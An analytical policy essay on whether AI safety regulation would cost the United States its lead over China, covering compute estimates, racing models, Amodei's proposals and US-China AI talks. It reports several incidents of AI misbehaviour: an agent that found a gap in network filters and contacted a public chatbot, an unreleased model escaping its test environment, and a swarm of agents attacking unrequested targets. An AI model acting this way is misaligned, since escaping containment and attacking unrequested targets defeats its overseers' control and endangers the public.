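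The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how other policies would affect the US lead. Losing a tenth of American computing power would shorten it by about two weeks, and losing half would shorten it by about three months.

Chhabra warns that an electricity shortage could hold back American data centres. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It also keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15 percent more. Slow permits for power lines and data centres are also a form of regulation. If they held back a large share of new computing power, they could shorten the lead more than a month of testing would, without making any model safer.

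Stricter chip controls could increase the lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that they would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China. By the calculation above, raising the advantage from 7 times to 11 would add only about two months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would require an advantage of 15 to 225 times if computing power were all that mattered. The company argues that computing power is also used to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the two countries' algorithms would not stay equal.

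Chinese laboratories have also been renting time on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost this rented access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

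If that meant China's best developers progressed at half their former speed, the American lead would grow by six months in a year, enough to offset six one-month delays. But Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm, and a company that releases models less often may make bigger improvements in each one. Other Chinese developers may have enough chips of their own.

#### Algorithms and theft

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years had come from better algorithms. Ideas for better algorithms spread when researchers publish papers and when employees change jobs, so a lead based on them is harder to protect than one based on chips. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

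Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's and New York's laws use that number as the threshold for a frontier model, so they may burden the best models even less than lawmakers expected.

Theft could end a lead overnight. If a rival has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing the best American model, and the lead is six months, the expected loss is 0.6 months a year. A security rule that halved the risk would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. It would therefore protect the lead as long as it delayed developers by less than nine days a year. (The 10 percent is invented, but a rule of this kind could plausibly increase the lead.)

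### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. An agent in a closed test environment had found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and the company's services for developers kept running.

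Eleven days is 6 percent of a six-month lead and 12 percent of a three-month one. But OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the incident occurred and planned to start a new one. If the abandoned run had been going for a month, the company lost about six weeks in total.

It was also OpenAI's second pause in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had slowed its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. A developer that stopped for eleven days every quarter would be about 12 percent slower and would lose a six-month lead in a little over four years.

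The United States did not visibly lose ground after the September pause. By November 11 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became available to download that month, was 64 days behind the American model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, whereas Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind. The pause can't explain the smaller gap, because Claude Fable 5.1 had come out almost three weeks before the pause began.

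A national lead can therefore survive a pause at one leading company, because that company's domestic competitors keep working. The episode is weaker evidence about the effects of a law that would delay all of them at once. Anthropic had also paused some training after safety incidents, but not at the same time or to the same extent. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have released without the pause.

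### What is a lead of a few months worth?

In commerce, the leader can charge more until a cheaper model can do the same job. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open ones sharply reduce the cost of tasks AI can already do. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that needs the best model may be willing to pay $85, but one whose task DeepSeek can handle has little reason to care who is ahead.

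A lead is also worth little until people use the technology. Suppose the American army takes 18 months to approve and install a new model, while China's army takes 6. With a six-month lead, the American army would be using a model from the frontier of 18 months ago, and the Chinese army one equivalent to the frontier of 12 months ago. The country with the better laboratories would be six months behind in practice. In general, the lead in use is

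*L* + *A*<sub>follower</sub> − *A*<sub>leader</sub>,

where *A* is the time each country takes to adopt a new model. Cutting six months from military procurement would do as much for this kind of lead as doubling a six-month lead in the laboratory.

Chhabra treats adoption as a separate contest that the United States could lose even if it builds the best models. China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's, so it has more factories in which to use AI. China is also ahead in downloadable models. By Raschka's measure, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026, while China's Kimi was about three months behind. That lead could help China win users in countries that want to run AI on their own computers.

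*2028* nevertheless treats the capability of the best models as more important than adoption. It argues that better models also win customers, and that armed forces could put some new capabilities to use within weeks. Such quick use is most plausible for hacking, which needs no new factories or vehicles.

Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much a lead of a few months can matter in cybersecurity. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. About five months later, the Chinese developer Zhipu had an open-weight model with similar abilities. In the meantime, organisations Anthropic had given access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and are describing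 its own programme, but the benefit to defenders was real. That benefit also depended on Anthropic delaying the model's general release, so in this case the United States gained by using part of its lead for caution.

### Could a small lead be decisive?

All of this changes if AI starts to improve itself quickly. According to *2028*, a country with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As AI models do more of this research themselves, the advantage compounds and becomes a lasting lead.

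Suppose AI capability, measured in some suitable unit, doubles every six months. A country with a six-month lead then has models twice as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time shrinks to one month and the lead remains six months, its models are 64 times as capable. A one-month delay would reduce the advantage from 2 times to about 1.8 times in the first case, and from 64 times to 32 times in the second.

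A delay matters most when a country's lead is already small. If the first country to reach some level of AI could permanently disable its rivals, the order of arrival would matter more than the margin. A one-month delay would then be harmless with a six-month lead but disastrous with a two-week one. Nobody knows what the lead will be when it counts, so each month of delay carries some risk. If the lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten months, a one-month delay raises the chance of arriving second by 10 percentage points. Someone who thinks coming second would be a catastrophe would consider that a very large risk to take for a month of testing.

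This is the most persuasive form of the competitiveness argument, but it holds only if three things are true at once. AI has to speed up research more than shortages of chips and electricity slow it down. The follower must be unable to steal or copy the leader's models. The leader must be able to turn better software into lasting power over a rival with nuclear weapons before that rival catches up. Anthropic itself says that calling the competition a race can give a false impression that there is a finish line.

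Public models show no sign yet that the American lead is compounding. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and Raschka put the best open-weight model three months behind in December 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. However, these estimates leave out the models that laboratories use for their own research, where a compounding lead would appear first. Compounding would also make testing more valuable, because a developer would have less time to notice a dangerous fault before the model helped to build its successor.

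## When slowing down alone loses the race and when it does not

How much a country loses by slowing down depends partly on how its rival responds. The rival might rush to take the lead, or it might feel less pressure and take more care too. Simple mathematical models of the rival's choice help identify when the competitiveness argument holds.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

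A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much capability matters. If µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and each extra win is worth *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety until *s* falls to 0.5. The other team does the same, so neither gains an advantage, and the risk of disaster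 is 50 percent. With *n* teams, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that value is 1 or more.

The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill twice as important | 0% | 33% | 42% |
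| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take more risk. AI developers publish their test scores, so the last column is probably the most realistic. In that case the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the next team, so a bigger lead lets it be more careful.

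### If a law binds only one team

Armstrong and colleagues' model is easy to extend to a law that applies to only one team, a case they did not consider. Suppose a law forces one of the two teams in the example to take every precaution. If the other team knows this, its best choice is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer has to skip as many precautions to win.

| | Regulated team succeeds | Rival succeeds | Disaster |
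|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team regulated | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| One regulated, rival becomes more careful | 33% | 54% | 12% |
| One regulated, rival changes nothing | 12.5% | 44% | 44% |
| Both regulated | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the second row, the regulated team finishes first only a third of the time, down from half without the law. But it is more likely to end up with an AI that works, because half of its wins without the law were disasters. Slowing down alone can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The third row shows the outcome that opponents of regulation fear, in which the law halves the regulated team's chance of success and barely reduces the risk of disaster.

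It is uncertain whether China would react as in the second row, because Beijing has both tightened and loosened its AI rules in response to competition.

### When a rule helps everyone and when it harms

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when an industry needs a safety rule. In their model, safety precautions reduce a safe team's payoff in every round of development. An unsafe team skips the precautions and moves *k* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams copy whichever behaviour earns more.

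When the race is short and the prize is large, the effect of a safety rule depends on two thresholds for *p*. If every team is unsafe, each earns *k*(1 − *p*) times what it would earn if every team were safe. With *k* = 1.5, all teams are better off unsafe when *p* is below 33 percent (1 − 1/*k*), so a safety rule would do harm. Above 33 percent, they would all be better off safe. But an unsafe team competing against a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it, so unsafe behaviour still spreads when *p* is below about 78 percent (1 − 1/(3*k*)). Between the two thresholds, a rule helps every team. Above 78 percent, teams are careful without one.

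In long races, the income teams earn along the way matters more than the final prize. Han and colleagues found that teams in these races can be too cautious, so society would gain from encouraging them to take more risks. But in the basic model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, a rule would be worthwhile at a lower value of *p*.

Both models assume a prize for finishing first, which Arbel and Tokson doubt exists. In both, teams can't steal or copy each other's work, and precautions only slow them down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams also choose their safety level once, so they can't learn from a near miss. The percentages show how much the result depends on the rival's response and on how much speed a team can gain by cutting corners, but because of these assumptions they are not forecasts.

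### Dario Amodei's attempt to do both

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the competitiveness argument but also wants strict regulation. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he told ChinaTalk that one argument against American AI laws was "absolutely correct", namely that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down. His solution was export controls on chips. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety and still be in front. One law could bind every American company, but he doubted that two hostile superpowers would hold back without compelling evidence of danger.

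In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* still called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. That June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Anthropic had previously supported only disclosure laws, because Amodei thought rules written too early would probably miss the real dangers. The June essay also called for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries.

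Then, on September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
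2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but it proposes a law with "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own development completely.

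His change of mind is consistent with his advice in 2025, when he told people who wanted a pause to find better evidence of danger first, but the timing is harder to reconcile. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. In 2025 he suggested giving up a quarter of a two-year lead, but a quarter of a six-month lead is only six weeks, and a year is longer than any 2026 estimate of the lead. The United States can't slow down for that long and stay ahead unless Chinese progress slows too. His plan therefore depends on an agreement with China, much more effective chip controls, or Chinese developers relying heavily on American models.

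### The replies

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported the September essay by that evening. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Trump wrote a series of posts that week about winning, and *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) endorsed the posts.

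The administration has been more willing to restrain developers than those posts suggest. Parekh writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that encouraged the whole industry to take steps like Anthropic's, such as letting in outside evaluators.

A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai stresses that Amodei's June essay goes beyond technical risk and also aims to tighten chip controls and secure democratic leadership in AI. Amodei is in effect asking China to slow down while promising to keep it short of chips.

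Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown would be convenient for the company in front, especially if it helped write the limits. But Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, which is a reason for the government to set the limits.

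In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. The comparison also has little bearing on the present, since China is months rather than years behind.

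### Can rules make a country more secure?

Some rules might protect a country's lead. The clearest example is a rule requiring developers to secure their model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. When a rival steals a model, the developer loses some business and the country loses part of its lead. Companies will therefore probably spend less on security than would be best for the country, and a rule can require the rest. Amodei's June proposal would require strong security and regular attempts to break in to test it.

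Amodei told ChinaTalk that he didn't want powerful models to reach China by theft or by open release. A security rule based on this reasoning, however, would limit American open-weight models, the part of the market where the United States is already behind.

Rules can also save time by preventing accidents. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days after one containment failure, and a serious accident could stop every American developer for much longer. If it stopped them for six months, a rule that delayed them by one week a year would make up for that delay by cutting the yearly chance of such an accident by about four percentage points. Nobody knows how much a given rule would reduce that chance, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one described in September's essay could take over much of the internet.

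The argument from public trust is less certain. Opposition to data centres could limit American computing power, and rules might reduce that opposition. But Amodei himself attributes it mainly to broader worries about the economy, which a test for biological weapons would not relieve.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, argues that a rule might slow a follower that copies the leader's models. *America First*, a newsletter post, observes that the case for coordinating with China depends on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States. Anyone who thinks China mostly copies therefore has less reason to insist on an agreement before the United States slows down.

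A review before release could even widen the gap between the two countries' laboratories. The developer can use its new model for research during the review, while foreign companies can't access it to train on its outputs. But this works only if the model is secure against theft and Chinese developers depend on copying.

### Is winning the best protection?

Supporters of speed argue that the most dangerous outcome is for a hostile or careless government to have the best AI. They say that being ahead lets a country defend itself and gives it time to be careful, and that falling behind would force it to live with its rival's choices. Amodei agrees with much of this, and expects the best AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use to do harm. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of weaknesses before others had a similar model, which supports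 this view.

This is a good reason to want a lead, but it applies mainly to dangers that come from a rival. If the danger is losing control of the AI, how carefully the winner built it matters more than who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that wins by taking no precautions always causes a disaster. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Winning also offers limited protection against criminals and terrorists, who can download a slightly weaker model a few months later.

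A large lead makes it easier for the leading country to be careful, but trying to win decisively can also create dangers. If China's leaders believed the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might cut more corners, steal more or threaten force.

### What an agreement would need

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and legal means to slow down together.

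#### Verification

Each country would need to know that the other was complying. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* cites nuclear arms control, where technical checks made agreements possible between governments that did not trust each other. AI is harder to check in some ways. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but an outside observer can't see whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. An inspector inside could see more, but might also learn commercial or military secrets. Amodei's embedded evaluators would give the US some practice with inspection, but China would have no obvious reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company.

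Any limit would also need regular revision. If better algorithms make the same computing power about six times as effective each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would still allow rapid progress.

#### Comparable limits

The United States and China would probably disagree about what counts as an equal burden. If both slowed to half speed, the American lead would last longer, because a country six months behind would need twelve months to reach the point where its rival is today. If both instead agreed not to go beyond a fixed level of capability, China would catch up while the United States waited at the limit. Either agreement would slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

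#### A reason to comply

In the two-team example above, each team has a 50 percent chance of success if both take every precaution. A team that secretly cut its safety level to 0.82 would raise its chance to 54 percent, so even a modest penalty would discourage cheating. If skill mattered only a quarter as much, cheating could raise a team's chance to as much as 79 percent. Reliable verification therefore matters most when cutting corners makes a team much faster.

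A slowdown might also benefit both the United States and China. The blog Continuations suggests that it would give AI companies time to earn back their investments, the United States time to fix its energy problems, and China time to build demand at home. An AI Impacts post questions how hard agreement would be, since several of the people who would have to agree already warn of enormous danger. That is a fair challenge to company executives, but the two governments would still need a way to verify compliance, and neither has publicly adopted a slowdown as a goal.

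### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when the American government tried to discuss AI safety. That changed in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On September 20 he met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The discussion did not include export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026). Leaving them out may have made a first agreement easier, but it also removed one of the main things the United States could offer in return for limits on Chinese AI.

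During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. The White House called the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

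The agreement commits both countries to talk but does not require either to slow down. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the summit as producing few breakthroughs, and contrasts Trump's dismissal of AI fears with Xi's more measured remark that the technology must develop under human control. Still, a warning channel could help each government judge whether the other has had an accident or launched an attack. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

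In November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He argued that they should show how two major powers can compete while leading responsibly. Meanwhile, both governments were still tightening their export controls.
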